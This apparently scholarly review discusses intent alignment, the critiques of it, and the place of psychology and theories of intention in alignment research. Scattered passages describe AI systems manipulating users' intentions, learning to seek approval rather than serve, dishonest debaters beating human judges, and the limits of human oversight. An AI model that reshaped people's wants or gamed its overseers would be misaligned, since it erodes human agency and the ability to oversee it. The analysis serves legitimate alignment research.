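A well-meaning principal could also give a powerful system the wrong goal. Some opponents of intent alignment think this is reason enough not to build such systems yet. They start from David Hume's point that people cannot work out how things ought to be solely from facts about how things are. Researchers could learn how to make a system do exactly what people intend and still not know what people ought to intend, a question moral philosophers have not settled.

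People have always had to act without settling which values are right. But until now, anyone with mistaken values has had limited power, and others could argue with them, vote them out or take them to court. A system powerful enough to transform the world by itself might make those checks useless and turn a small moral error into an atrocity, perhaps a permanent one. The opponents conclude that people should not yet give such a system any goals, and so should not build one. They call for a binding global moratorium, followed by a long period of moral reflection.

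Someone who doesn't know the right values can't build them into a machine, so ignorance of those values is not an argument for value alignment. If ignorance is the problem, intent alignment looks less dangerous, and Herd recommends it partly because it lets people change their minds. Opponents of intent alignment have a good reply, which is that being able to change an instruction only helps a principal who notices that it was a mistake. A principal who sincerely holds bad values will see nothing to correct in the results.

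Gabriel would reject the assumption that everything has to wait for the right moral theory, since he thinks people can agree on fair principles without one. But he shares some of the underlying worry. He notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal, that people today may be making similar errors, and that tying AI too closely to present-day morality would be a mistake.

Another difficulty with the argument is that anyone who recommends a moratorium on moral grounds already claims to know something about morality, at least that it is wrong to risk an irreversible catastrophe. Most people would add that torture is wrong and that curing diseases is good. So the disagreement is about whether such widely shared beliefs are enough to guide a system with that much power. They might be enough for a request to cure a disease, but they would not be enough to settle a conflict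 between two peoples who claim the same land. A system that could impose an answer to that conflict would be dangerous whichever side it obeyed.

### How serving people's intentions could change them

The arguments so far have assumed that the principal's intentions are fixed, whether good or bad. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI systems that aim to satisfy human intentions will come to shape those intentions, and that people will lose agency as a result. They define agency as having several worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them.

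Mitelut and colleagues present the argument using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The first diagram shows what they think most safety research assumes, though they admit this is their own impression of the field. Arrows lead from a person's intentions and judgements to the AI system's behaviour, but no arrows lead to the person, so nothing causes her intentions. In their alternative diagram, her biology, her society and the AI system all influence what she intends. This creates a loop in which she forms an intention, the system acts on it, its action changes her surroundings, and her surroundings change what she intends next.

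The loop lets the system succeed either by providing what the engineer wants or by changing what she wants to something easier to provide. Her agent could satisfy her by protecting her test records, for example, or by persuading her that the records do not matter and then deleting them.

Mitelut and colleagues describe an intent-aligned system as one that chooses the action $a_i$ according to

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{i}\; E_{AI}\big(H_{eval}(a_i),\, I\big)$$

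Here $I$ is the person's intention, $H_{eval}(a_i)$ is the value she would place on the action, and $E_{AI}$ is the system's estimate of how acceptable she would find it. The system looks for the action it predicts she would approve of most. The formula does not represent her future options, so it gives the system no reason to protect them. A very capable system might also propose actions that she cannot properly judge.

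Mitelut and colleagues doubt that people would notice if something else were choosing their goals, because psychologists have found that the feeling of control is an unreliable guide to actual control. On one leading theory, the brain predicts the result of a movement and compares the prediction with what happens. This lets a person tell whether she moved her own arm or someone else moved it, but not where the idea of moving it came from. In some experiments, researchers have led people to feel that they caused events they had nothing to do with.

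Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person choosing repeatedly among four options with the same average reward, to show how agency could disappear. When the value she placed on each option drifted at random, she chose all four about equally often over 10,000 steps. Then they added an AI system that recommended whichever option it estimated she valued most, and each recommendation slightly raised the value of that option to her. The nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but she ended up choosing a single option nearly all the time. The effect was weaker but still occurred when the AI system based its recommendations only on her original values.

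The result is less surprising than the fraction makes it seem. If random pushes are as likely to go up as down, they mostly cancel out, and 10,000 of them typically add up to about 100 times the size of one push. If 10,000 nudges all go towards the same option, and each is 1/200 the size of a push, they add up to 50 pushes. So over a long run the two influences are roughly comparable, but only the nudges favour the option that is already ahead.

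The simulation also supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. Mitelut and colleagues argue that changing people's intentions is an optimal strategy for an intent-aligned system, which will therefore converge on it. But they built the influence into their simulation, and the system just recommends what it estimates is best. It does not discover that it can influence the person and then exploit this. The simulation shows that such a system can narrow a person's choices without aiming to, if she trusts it and its advice changes her tastes. The stronger claim also requires that the system scores its success by her later approval, that it can change that approval more easily than it can do the task, and that it has no other reason to leave her intentions alone.

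A defender of intent alignment will object to the first of these conditions. Christiano's assistant is trying to do what H wants, not to obtain her approval, and people generally do not want anyone to manipulate them. A commenter on *Agency engineering*, an earlier forum post with the same argument, similarly distinguished AI that only seems aligned from truly aligned AI, which would protect people from such influence. The post's author replied that society shapes what people want, and that nobody understands the process well enough to say what protecting it would involve. If an AI system's solution seems acceptable, people may not be able to tell whether it is a good solution or whether the system has changed their standards.

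Christiano's definition doesn't say when H has to want the thing. If it means what she will want later, the system can succeed by changing what she wants. If it means what she wants now, the system can respect her present wish not to be manipulated, but it also has to let her change her mind for good reasons. For example, the engineer might read the old records and sensibly decide that she no longer needs them. So the system has to distinguish informing her from manipulating her, and her current wants may not settle which is which. Großmann uses "performative target shift" for the general problem that an AI system can change the values by which people judge it. This problem also affects value alignment if the target is the values people actually hold.

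Mitelut and colleagues want developers to make the preservation of agency a separate goal. For one person, they would add to the formula above a term of the form

$$K'(F_t,a)=\sum_i U_i(a)\, f(g_{i,t+1})$$

$F_t$ is the total value of the goals open to her now, and $f(g_{i,t+1})$ is the value of goal $i$ after the action, taking into account whether she can still achieve it. The weight $U_i(a)$ is 1 if the action leaves the goal at least as valuable as before, and otherwise a penalty value, $\zeta_i$. As written, the formula adds no penalty for the worst kind of loss, because if an action puts a goal completely out of reach and its value falls to zero, the penalty is multiplied by zero. Penalising the size of the drop instead would fix this.

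Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being, so someone has to decide which goals those are. Protecting agency in their sense therefore requires some of the moral judgement that intent alignment was supposed to avoid. They also concede that no system could calculate how its actions would affect everyone's future options, and suggest checking proposed actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead.

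### Wants as the wrong kind of target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether developers should aim AI at what people want at all. They criticise a set of assumptions they call preferentist: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and that aligning AI with a person means satisfying her preferences or, with many people, their combined preferences. Utility is a number representing how much someone prefers an outcome. Many training methods rely on such a number, including those that learn a reward function from people's comparisons of a model's answers.

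People often face two options that they can't rank but aren't exactly indifferent between, and a single number for each option can't represent this. Suppose someone can't decide between becoming a musician and becoming a lawyer. An extra £100 a year for lawyers probably wouldn't settle her choice, as it would if she were exactly indifferent. She may care about things that she has no common scale for comparing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers could represent such cases with several numbers or a range, or could study how people combine different values when they have to choose.

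They also argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, often for a particular situation, and that the preferences change when the situation does. For example, a student who is taking a course to learn may ask an AI tutor for the answer to an exercise. At midnight before a deadline she may prefer to get the answer, but a week later she may prefer to learn how to solve it. If the tutor's job is to satisfy her preferences, it isn't clear which one it should satisfy.

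Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms that fit their social roles. A good tutor, for example, gives a hint first because a tutor's role is to help people learn. A system with a narrow job would follow norms specific to its task, while a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. They say the people a system affects should negotiate its norms. Different systems would have different norms, so nobody would have to align a single powerful AI with the preferences of all humanity. Their paper covers a lot of ground quickly, and they do not claim to have argued decisively for any one thesis.

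This still leaves the problem of what to do when people cannot meet and negotiate. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel, address it in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025). Contractualists hold that what is morally permissible depends on what the people affected would agree to. No person or machine has the time and information to work out an ideal agreement for every decision. Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems should approximate these agreements, choosing a method for each case that uses limited resources efficiently.

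They base this on a theory of human moral thinking from *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024). Psychologists have evidence that people sometimes judge an action by its consequences, sometimes by rules and sometimes by what those involved would accept. On this theory, all three methods approximate the same ideal agreement but take different amounts of effort, and people choose among them by balancing effort against accuracy. An AI system might do the same. It could normally just follow a standing rule against reading other people's messages, but work through what each person affected would object to when a case is unusual and a lot is at stake. Levine and colleagues report that a simple prompting method can encourage a model to make this kind of choice.

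Terms that people would accept are not always fair, since someone who badly needs a deal may accept poor ones. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest modifying the theory to centre on impartial deliberation. A system that followed their version would have to disregard bargaining power, which brings the theory closer to Gabriel's earlier search for fair principles.

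Defenders of intent alignment can reply that they were never committed to preferentism. An intention is not a utility function, and Christiano left the meaning of "what H wants" open. Herd's good employee also seems a lot like the good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. The two would behave alike on most requests, because doing what the user means is a large part of an assistant's role.

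Herd's system and a role-based system differ when a user wants something that the role forbids. Herd's system would refuse only if its principal had told it to, whereas a role-based system would refuse because the norms of its role rule the request out. The role-based approach therefore depends on the norms being good, but some existing roles are bad, and companies are inventing new roles for AI faster than anyone is negotiating standards for them. These proposals also still require a system to find out what people want. Contractualism requires it to understand many people, rather than the one person intent alignment requires, because it can't estimate what people would agree to without knowing what matters to each of them.

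### Which objections reject intent alignment

Most of these objections claim only that intent alignment is not enough. Gabriel would give people considerable freedom to direct AI systems through their intentions, within moral limits. Mitelut and colleagues say they would accept a version of intent alignment that included preserving people's long-term agency, although they also suggest that a safe system might not need to follow human intentions at all. The argument from moral ignorance counts against building any very powerful AI now, and does not favor one that acts on its own values.

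The critics who want societal alignment to come first do not consider intent alignment desirable, at least until institutions exist to control it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and Levine and colleagues reject it as the ultimate aim even once those institutions exist. They think an AI system should usually do what its user wants, but only because its role, or an agreement among the people it affects, calls for it.

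## Arguments for and against using psychology in alignment research

An AI system has to find out what people want, whether it serves one person's intentions or follows terms that many people would accept. Psychologists have long studied how people judge, choose and explain themselves, but most alignment researchers come from computer science and mathematics. Several groups think this is a mistake, and some of them want psychologists to help define human values. Others go further and say that alignment is mostly a problem about people, or that AI systems should reason the way their users do.

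### Early calls for psychologists

In 2017, some people concerned with AI safety noticed that advice for newcomers recommended degrees in computer science and mathematics and rarely mentioned psychology. According to one argument from that time, defining human values is a core problem of AI safety, and only a research programme focused on psychology can make sense of it. The argument starts with ordinary concepts such as "man", which nobody has managed to define without counterexamples. People still use the word without trouble, probably because their brains have built statistical models of what counts as a man. Moral concepts seem to be similar. Philosophers have searched for about 2,500 years for principles that pick out good actions, without agreeing on any. If people judge what is good using complicated learned models, there may be no short list of principles to find. A developer who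 wants a system to judge as people do would then need psychologists to study how those models work.

The same reasoning applies to intentions. "Tidy" has no strict definition either, and the engineer's agent has to interpret the word as she does. Psychologists might also study how people keep a concept while their understanding of the world changes. An AI built to make diamonds might learn enough physics to discard its original description of diamonds, but it would still have to recognise what its maker wanted. People manage this kind of change, so studying them might show how a machine could.

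Linsefors, who describes herself as a physics and maths nerd, issued a similar call with three co-signatories. She thinks people should have a clearer idea of what "values" and "want" mean before they tell a powerful AI to work out their values and do whatever they want. She knows her own preferences fairly well within the range of her experience, but they conflict and change over time, and she thinks extrapolating from them to very different futures would be extremely dangerous. She did not know whether psychologists had already answered her questions, which was one reason she wanted them to join.

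Linsefors also asked for case studies of friendliness in existing agents, such as humans and organisations, which later proposals mostly leave out. She wanted to know what makes people care about others and whether developers could reproduce it. This research would examine why an agent tries to help, so it concerns the machine's side of Christiano's definition. She rated her proposal as having high expected value but very high variance. Neither call included evidence that psychologists could deliver the requested research.

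### Testing alignment methods on people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, argue more specifically that only experiments can show which methods of teaching AI systems what people want will work, and that most AI safety researchers lack the background to run them. They start with a simple method in which developers ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better, train a model on the answers, and then train the system to do well by that model's standards. If people always answered reliably and accurately, the only remaining uncertainty would be about machine learning, but people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can't think through very long problems. The form of a question also matters. Someone asked whether she prefers A or B may give a better answer if she is asked to consider a particular argument.

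Irving and Askell concentrate on a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The first has no reply and loses. The judge doesn't need to know about the express service beforehand. They hypothesise that the best way to play this game is to give true and useful answers, because a capable judge will find an honest debater's points more consistent than a liar's.

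Whether this is right depends on the judge. Debate will lead judges to better answers if they drop a bias when a debater points it out, but to worse ones if they welcome any argument that supports the bias, because systems trained to win will learn to supply such arguments. Irving and Askell therefore suspect that debate improves the decisions of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the decisions of those below it. They say this is only an intuition, and that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short. They did not know whether most people are above or below it.

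"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed using people in place of AI debaters, because no AI system in 2019 could hold a realistic debate. Two people who know the answer to a question argue in front of a third who doesn't, and one of the debaters has to lie. The experimenters need questions with known answers so they can tell which side should have won. The false answer has to be plausible, and the judge needs at least a few facts to check. The debaters also have to be good at debating, because honest people beating clumsy liars reveals little about AI systems that have been trained until they win. Experimenters would therefore need to train the debaters before they could test the judges.

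Irving and Askell tried a few informal versions of debate. In one, only the debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each could show the judge a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller parts of the picture. However, a judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to lie fluently at speed, though an AI might not. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson present believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. In a second expert debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert. Irving and Askell don't treat these trials as real data.

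Later human studies at OpenAI found more serious problems. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by making arguments with flaws that were hard to find. Researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity, but the agenda notes that more recent human experiments have not used it, and recommends trying to replicate its benefit. These studies are the best evidence that the approach is useful, because people found weaknesses in an alignment method without an AI that could exploit them. Irving and Askell had argued that early negative results would be valuable because they leave time to try something else.

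### Alignment as a human problem

Irving also contributed to a broader argument from the Institute. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that alignment is largely a problem about people, because developers rely on human judgement at every stage. People select training data, express the preferences that models learn from, audit the finished systems and oversee them at work. Voudouris and colleagues think researchers have paid strikingly little attention to how people make these judgements. They name five bottlenecks, each of which could affect the engineer when she checks her agent's work:

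| Bottleneck in human supervision | How it might affect the engineer |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | She approves a plan to "clear out clutter" but would reject the same plan if the agent called it "deleting old records" |
| Plural and contested values | Her colleagues use the folder too, and disagree about what to keep |
| Limited attention and throughput | By the two-hundredth file, she is approving deletions without reading the names |
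| Limited counterfactual reasoning | She can't easily say what she would have wanted if she had known that the server was gone |
| Expertise-limited verification | She can't tell from the agent's code which files it will delete |

For Voudouris and colleagues, the central task is to strengthen human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI systems produce more work, including work that people can't check unaided. Some of the same researchers planned a half-day workshop for the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting, and Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, set out four questions for it:

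- What should AI be aligned with, if people's values depend on context, differ between cultures and change over time?
- How can weaker agents supervise stronger ones?
- How does interacting with AI change people's values, and what should alignment researchers do about it?
- What do the ratings that people give AI systems actually measure?

The last question draws on decades of research into judgement. For example, adding an irrelevant third option may change which of two options people prefer. The organisers say researchers have rarely applied such findings to how people rate open-ended written answers.

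*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study that Voudouris helped to lead, shows how hard it may be to strengthen human supervision. The researchers collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people working without help were right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was right 65.3% of the time. But on 12.7% of all the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to trust would have been right 78% of the time.

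Other raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for people without help. On the questions Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher than that of people without help. A second method, in which Google's Gemini divided each question into parts and suggested answers to many of them, showed the same pattern. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparisons are observational, so they can't be sure that the help caused the difference. The raters also weren't judging debates, so the study does not test Irving and Askell's threshold. But it suggests that AI help can make people's errors more like the AI's, which makes them less useful as supervisors.

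### AI that reasons as its users do

The proposals so far use psychology to improve what people tell AI systems. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, want psychology to influence how the systems reason. They argue that when a lot is at stake, some people will delegate decisions only to an AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that reports its reasoning truthfully. One of their examples is a doctor whose hospital requires her to use AI to decide which dying patient receives a kidney.

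They surveyed 150 people in the United States to test demand for such systems. Participants read about three imaginary AI systems that were equally accurate. One could not explain its decisions. Another explained them truthfully but reasoned in ways that could feel foreign. The third explained them truthfully and mirrored the way "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem. When asked whether they could imagine any situation in which they would prefer the third, 86.6% said yes. This was easy to agree to, since a participant only had to think of one situation. When asked about 16 specific areas, a statistically significant majority chose the third system in five, including moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting. People were least likely to care which system they had for tasks like forecasting the weather and scheduling meetings.

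These answers don't show that people want an AI to reason as *they* do. Someone who distrusts her own judgement about bail might choose the third system because a thoughtful, informed person would reason better than she would. In another part of the survey, Keswani and colleagues asked about this more directly, using self-driving cars and kidney allocation as examples. Just over a quarter of participants considered it essential that the AI decide as they themselves would with enough time and information, and about another quarter considered it very desirable. The researchers describe the survey as a pilot that needs to be repeated in other countries.

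Reasoning like someone is also different from trying to do what she wants. A con artist may follow his victim's reasoning perfectly while working against her, and a loyal accountant may serve her client well by thinking in ways the client could never follow. But a principal may want a decision made for certain reasons, which makes the reasoning part of what she asked for. Keswani and colleagues cite research on military medics, who were willing to let colleagues with a different tolerance for personal risk decide which patients to treat first, within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured members of his own group.

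Keswani and colleagues suggest studying how people reason by tracking which information they look at first, asking them to think aloud, and comparing the results with their choices. These sources may conflict. A hiring manager may say she values varied educational backgrounds but keep choosing graduates of elite universities. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the AI show her the conflict and ask how she wants to resolve it. The engineer's agent could likewise show her that her habit of deleting old files fits more than one account of what she wants, and ask which is right.

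### What carries over to intentions

Most of these texts discuss values and judgement, with little about intentions. Irving and Askell use "values" to mean roughly whatever makes people choose one option over another, corrected by reflection, which is closest to what Gabriel calls informed preferences. Keswani and colleagues want AI to match how a user would reason given enough time and information, which is also an idealised version of the person. An intention can be much more limited. The engineer can intend to have a tidy folder by Friday without having a consistent set of values. So the argument that developers need psychologists to define human values is weaker for intent alignment, because an agent can often do what she means without a general account of her values.

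The work on supervision carries over much better. Herd expects principals to catch an obedient system's mistakes by questioning it and reviewing its plans, so his proposal depends on how well people do this. If the engineer asks her agent to explain a plan and the explanation makes her less likely to notice the plan's flaws, asking won't protect her records. Shi and colleagues' results point to this kind of effect.

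Debate is harder to transfer. In the photograph game, the experimenters know whether the picture shows a cat. When two systems debate what the engineer means by "tidy", she is the main authority on the answer, and the debate may change her mind. Experimenters could still borrow the idea of using people in place of AI. They could ask one person to write an instruction and record what she wants done, give a second person only the instruction, and compare the result with the record. This would work only if the first person had a definite intention, which some psychological findings call into question.

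### Doubts about psychology

Some people agree that AI safety has neglected psychology but think the neglect is sensible. They argue that having a mind gives everyone opinions about minds, many of them badly wrong. They also think training in psychology doesn't teach people to think as precisely as AI safety requires, and that researchers should learn mathematics first. A popular belief that psychology will solve the problem might encourage people without technical expertise to do dangerous work. A cognitive science student replied that mathematics, AI and computer science made up more than 60% of their studies.

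A better reply is that precise methods can rest on a mistaken picture of people. Keswani and colleagues describe several studies that model moral choices by assuming that people weight each consideration and add up the total. The studies did not test this assumption. Other researchers interviewed people and found that many use rules with cut-off points, which such a formula can't represent, however precisely the weights are estimated. But the objection does limit who can help, because the experiments that Irving and Askell propose need people trained in designing careful studies, not just people interested in the human mind.

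Philosophers have a different objection, that psychologists can discover what people think is good but not what is good. If most people in a country are racist, a survey of their values will record racism. Defenders of the 2017 argument answer that nobody has a better test of a moral theory than whether it survives everyone's objections. Their critics reply that physicists also test theories by trying to refute them, and no one concludes that physics is a branch of psychology. The critics seem right, so psychology can't provide a complete basis for value alignment. The objection has much less force against intent alignment, because what the engineer wants is a fact about her even if she is wrong to want it.

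*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that using observed human behaviour as the target can build people's biases into AI systems and limit what the systems discover by confining them to human perspectives. This is a problem for any system meant to act or reason as people do, including under Keswani and colleagues' approach, which would let users mark the reasoning they want the system to avoid. An intent-aligned agent doesn't have to imitate anyone, so it can use the engineer's past deletions as evidence of what she wants without copying them.

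Many published findings in psychology have failed to replicate, and one commenter on the early calls suggested that AI researchers had perhaps been prudent to ignore the field. *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* criticises psychology for weak theoretical foundations, neglect of computational skills and too much emphasis on testing for effects. It is just as critical of AI for confusing the systems engineers build with theories of the mind, but it concludes that the two fields can work together fruitfully, for example by studying the limits of computational models of human thought. The theory may be weakest where alignment researchers need it most. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026), participants at a workshop on human-AI alignment most often named insufficient theory of how people and AI interact as the barrier to progress.

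Irving and Askell have a partial answer. Psychologists usually want results that hold for people in everyday life, but a developer can train the judges, choose the good ones and avoid questions that people answer badly. She may also need to know only that one form of debate works better than another, and that ranking is more likely to hold for future systems than an exact success rate. This makes weak theory less of a problem, but it doesn't help with unreliable experiments, because a developer who relies on a chance result to choose between two methods could still choose the worse one.

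Recent progress has most strengthened the objection that capable models may learn what people want without help from psychologists. Herd already relies on language models to understand most of what people mean. If a model can predict that the engineer would want to keep her records, it may not matter that nobody has a theory of how she forms intentions.

But someone still has to check the prediction. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which considers leaving alignment research to AI agents, argues that training them on human feedback isn't enough for tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may approve work that is wrong. Using a second model as the checker has limits too. Shi and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's errors, so people could catch mistakes that the second model missed. This supports keeping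 people involved, but it does not guarantee that psychologists can make them good enough at checking. Psychologists may also have little time to try. Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's (2026) summary of an interview with him.

Even perfect human judgements would leave part of the alignment problem unsolved. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) defines alignment much as Christiano does, but argues that solving it requires understanding how training data shapes a model's internal structure and its behaviour in new situations. For example, the workshop organisers note that training a model on insecure computer code can make it misbehave in many unrelated settings. Researchers studying how people rate answers would probably not have predicted this. The claim that alignment is *largely*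 a human problem is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, although flawed human judgement can clearly cause alignment to fail.

### Where psychology fits in Christiano's definition

Christiano says an aligned system can still make psychological errors, but he also includes clarifying "what H wants" in the alignment problem. How much psychology can contribute to alignment depends on which of these two statements one follows.

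If alignment is only about motives, a psychologist who helps the assistant learn that H prefers oranges makes it more useful but no more aligned. Much of the work that Keswani and colleagues propose would count as improving competence, and companies have commercial reasons to pay for some of it anyway. Psychologists could still contribute to alignment by studying the people who train the system. Developers shape a system's motives partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. If people often approve answers that merely look good, the system may learn to seek approval instead of trying to do what H wants. Irving and Askell warn that an AI trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate highest. Linsefors's question about what makes people care about one another would also matter if the answer applied to machines.

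If alignment includes clarifying "what H wants", psychologists have a more central role, because a developer can't say what the system should be trying to do until someone has said what wanting involves. Psychologists can't settle alone whether the agent should go by the engineer's words, her habits or what she would choose if she knew more, because that is partly a question about which of these deserves authority over the agent. But they can find out whether people have what a definition refers to. If the engineer would choose to keep the records if she heard about the failed test first, but to delete them if she heard about the dead server first, she has no single informed preference for the agent to follow. Irving and Askell quote Sugden's warning that a human is not "a neoclassically rational entity encased in" an error-prone shell. If so, a developer can't find out what people really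 want just by correcting for their biases.

One could combine the two readings by counting the concept of wanting as part of alignment and facts about a particular person as part of competence. But the system that keeps buying apples shows how hard that line is to draw, and where it falls also depends on what people are like. If H usually knows what she wants before the assistant asks, clarifying the concept is a modest task, and most of the remaining work is a matter of competence. If she often decides only when asked, the assistant has no earlier intention to discover, and the way it asks partly determines what she will want.

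## Whether people have definite intentions and can report them

An assistant can ask H what she intends, but this works only if she already has an intention and can describe it. The evidence suggests that people often have a definite intention to bring something about, a much less definite one about how, and only a rough idea of why they chose it.

### Intentions as partial plans

In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that an intention is more than a mixture of desires and beliefs. He calls people planning creatures, who decide in advance what to do, sometimes by picking one of several equally attractive options, and then arrange their other activities around the choice. Someone can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper, even if she knows she can't do both. But it would be a mistake to intend both, because no plan consistent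 with her beliefs could include both intentions.

An observer could use this requirement to check a guess about someone's intentions, but Bratman's best-known example shows that the check needs care. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target, and he knows that both games will shut down if he is about to hit both targets. It still makes sense to aim at both, because that improves his chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target, he seems to have hit it intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the other, since he was trying equally hard to hit each. Intending to hit both would be irrational. Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without having intended exactly that.

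The same thing happens when people delegate. A user might tell an AI agent to request two appointments at the same hour because both are hard to get. She is trying for each of them, but she doesn't intend to keep both. An agent that understood this would cancel one if both requests succeeded.

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used this theory to design an artificial agent. They note that thinking takes time and the world may change in the meantime, so neither a person nor a machine can keep weighing every option. Plans reduce the number of options to consider. For example, someone who plans to attend a meeting has to work out how to get there on time, but she can ignore any option that would make her miss it.

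A person can also leave much of a plan open. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a woman plans to give a lecture, pick up a book on the way back, go to a meeting and collect her child from school, but hasn't decided what to do between the meeting and the school run. Her plan is partial in time. It is also partial in structure, because she has decided to buy the book but not which route to take or which credit card to use. Bratman and colleagues consider this sensible because people can't foresee everything, so a detailed plan for the distant future would often be wasted effort. People only need to fill in the steps by the time they have to act.

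When someone runs her own errands, she fills these gaps from what else she knows about her day. Bratman and colleagues point out that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is consistent with a plan to buy a book, but not with a plan to pay for the book in cash. Someone who made both plans can see the problem, but an assistant who knows only about the book can't, and might choose a shop that takes only cash. An instruction usually tells an assistant the end and perhaps one or two of the means, but rarely the other plans that would rule out some ways of reaching that end.

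The engineer who asks for a tidy folder by Friday may have no intention about her old test records. She has settled the result and the deadline, but may never have considered whether to delete or archive the records. Some choices would still be better than others. Suppose she also plans to write up the first year's tests next month. Deleting the records would conflict with that plan, even if she hasn't noticed. Even if she has made no decision about the records, the agent can still discover which decisions would fit her other plans.

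Bratman and colleagues' design also deals with surprises. Their agent normally discards options that conflict with its plans, but certain problems and opportunities make it stop and reconsider. If too many events have this effect, the plans no longer save it any work, and if too few do, it carries on when it should have changed course. People who act for themselves make this adjustment as they go. When the engineer delegates the job, her agent discovers that the backup server is gone and has to judge whether she would want to reconsider, which people seldom specify in an instruction.

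### Doubts about the planning theory

Bratman's requirements are standards for rational planning, so they don't establish how orderly most people's plans are. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, which reviews his later essays for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that on his view anyone who disregards these requirements shows herself to be incompetent. Bratman has since asked, in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), why they should count as norms of rationality and whether a planner would still accept them on reflection. People do double-book themselves, so an assistant that assumes its user's plans are consistent will sometimes be wrong.

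Some philosophers of cognitive science raise a deeper objection. They draw on reinforcement learning to argue that people choose means and ends together, by simulating sequences of actions and their possible outcomes. If this is right, an assistant can't treat the end as fixed while it works out the means. The engineer might care less about a tidy folder once she learned that tidying it properly would take two days.

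Other philosophers doubt that intention is an inner state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, in which intending to do something means already being on the way to doing it. On this view, someone who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday has already begun, even if she has taken no visible step. The view has trouble with intentions with complicated content, such as the intention to drink wine or beer with dinner. Those cases matter for assistants whichever theory is right, because an intention can be definite even when more than one outcome would satisfy it. If a diner intends to have wine or beer, there is no further fact about which one she "really" intends for an assistant to discover.

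### What people call intentional

Anyone who asks people about intentions needs them to understand the word in roughly the same way. In 1997 Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe tested whether they do, and Malle summarises the results in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (1997). In the first study, participants judged how intentional 20 described behaviours were, and their agreement was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Giving some of them a definition of "intentional" made no difference to average agreement, so they were apparently using a concept they already had. However, this kind of coefficient describes the ratings taken together, so with many participants it can be very high even when any two of them often disagree.

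When other participants defined the concept, they reliably mentioned a desire for an outcome, a belief that the behaviour would lead to it, an intention to perform the behaviour, and awareness of performing it. A third study found that skill also matters. If someone wants a coin to land on heads and it does, people say he made it land on heads intentionally only if they have evidence that he has learned how. But they will say he *intended* it even without the skill. So ordinary speakers distinguish intending something from doing it intentionally, much as Bratman does.

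Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the first study with groups of 46 and 817 people. They specified their methods in advance and again found high agreement and no effect of giving a definition. On average, participants rated behaviour as more intentional when they took the perspective of the person acting than when they took an observer's. People may therefore see somewhat more intention in their own behaviour than others would.

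Knobe later found that moral judgement affects these answers. For *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), he gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story about the chairman of a company. The vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. About half the participants read this version, and the others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

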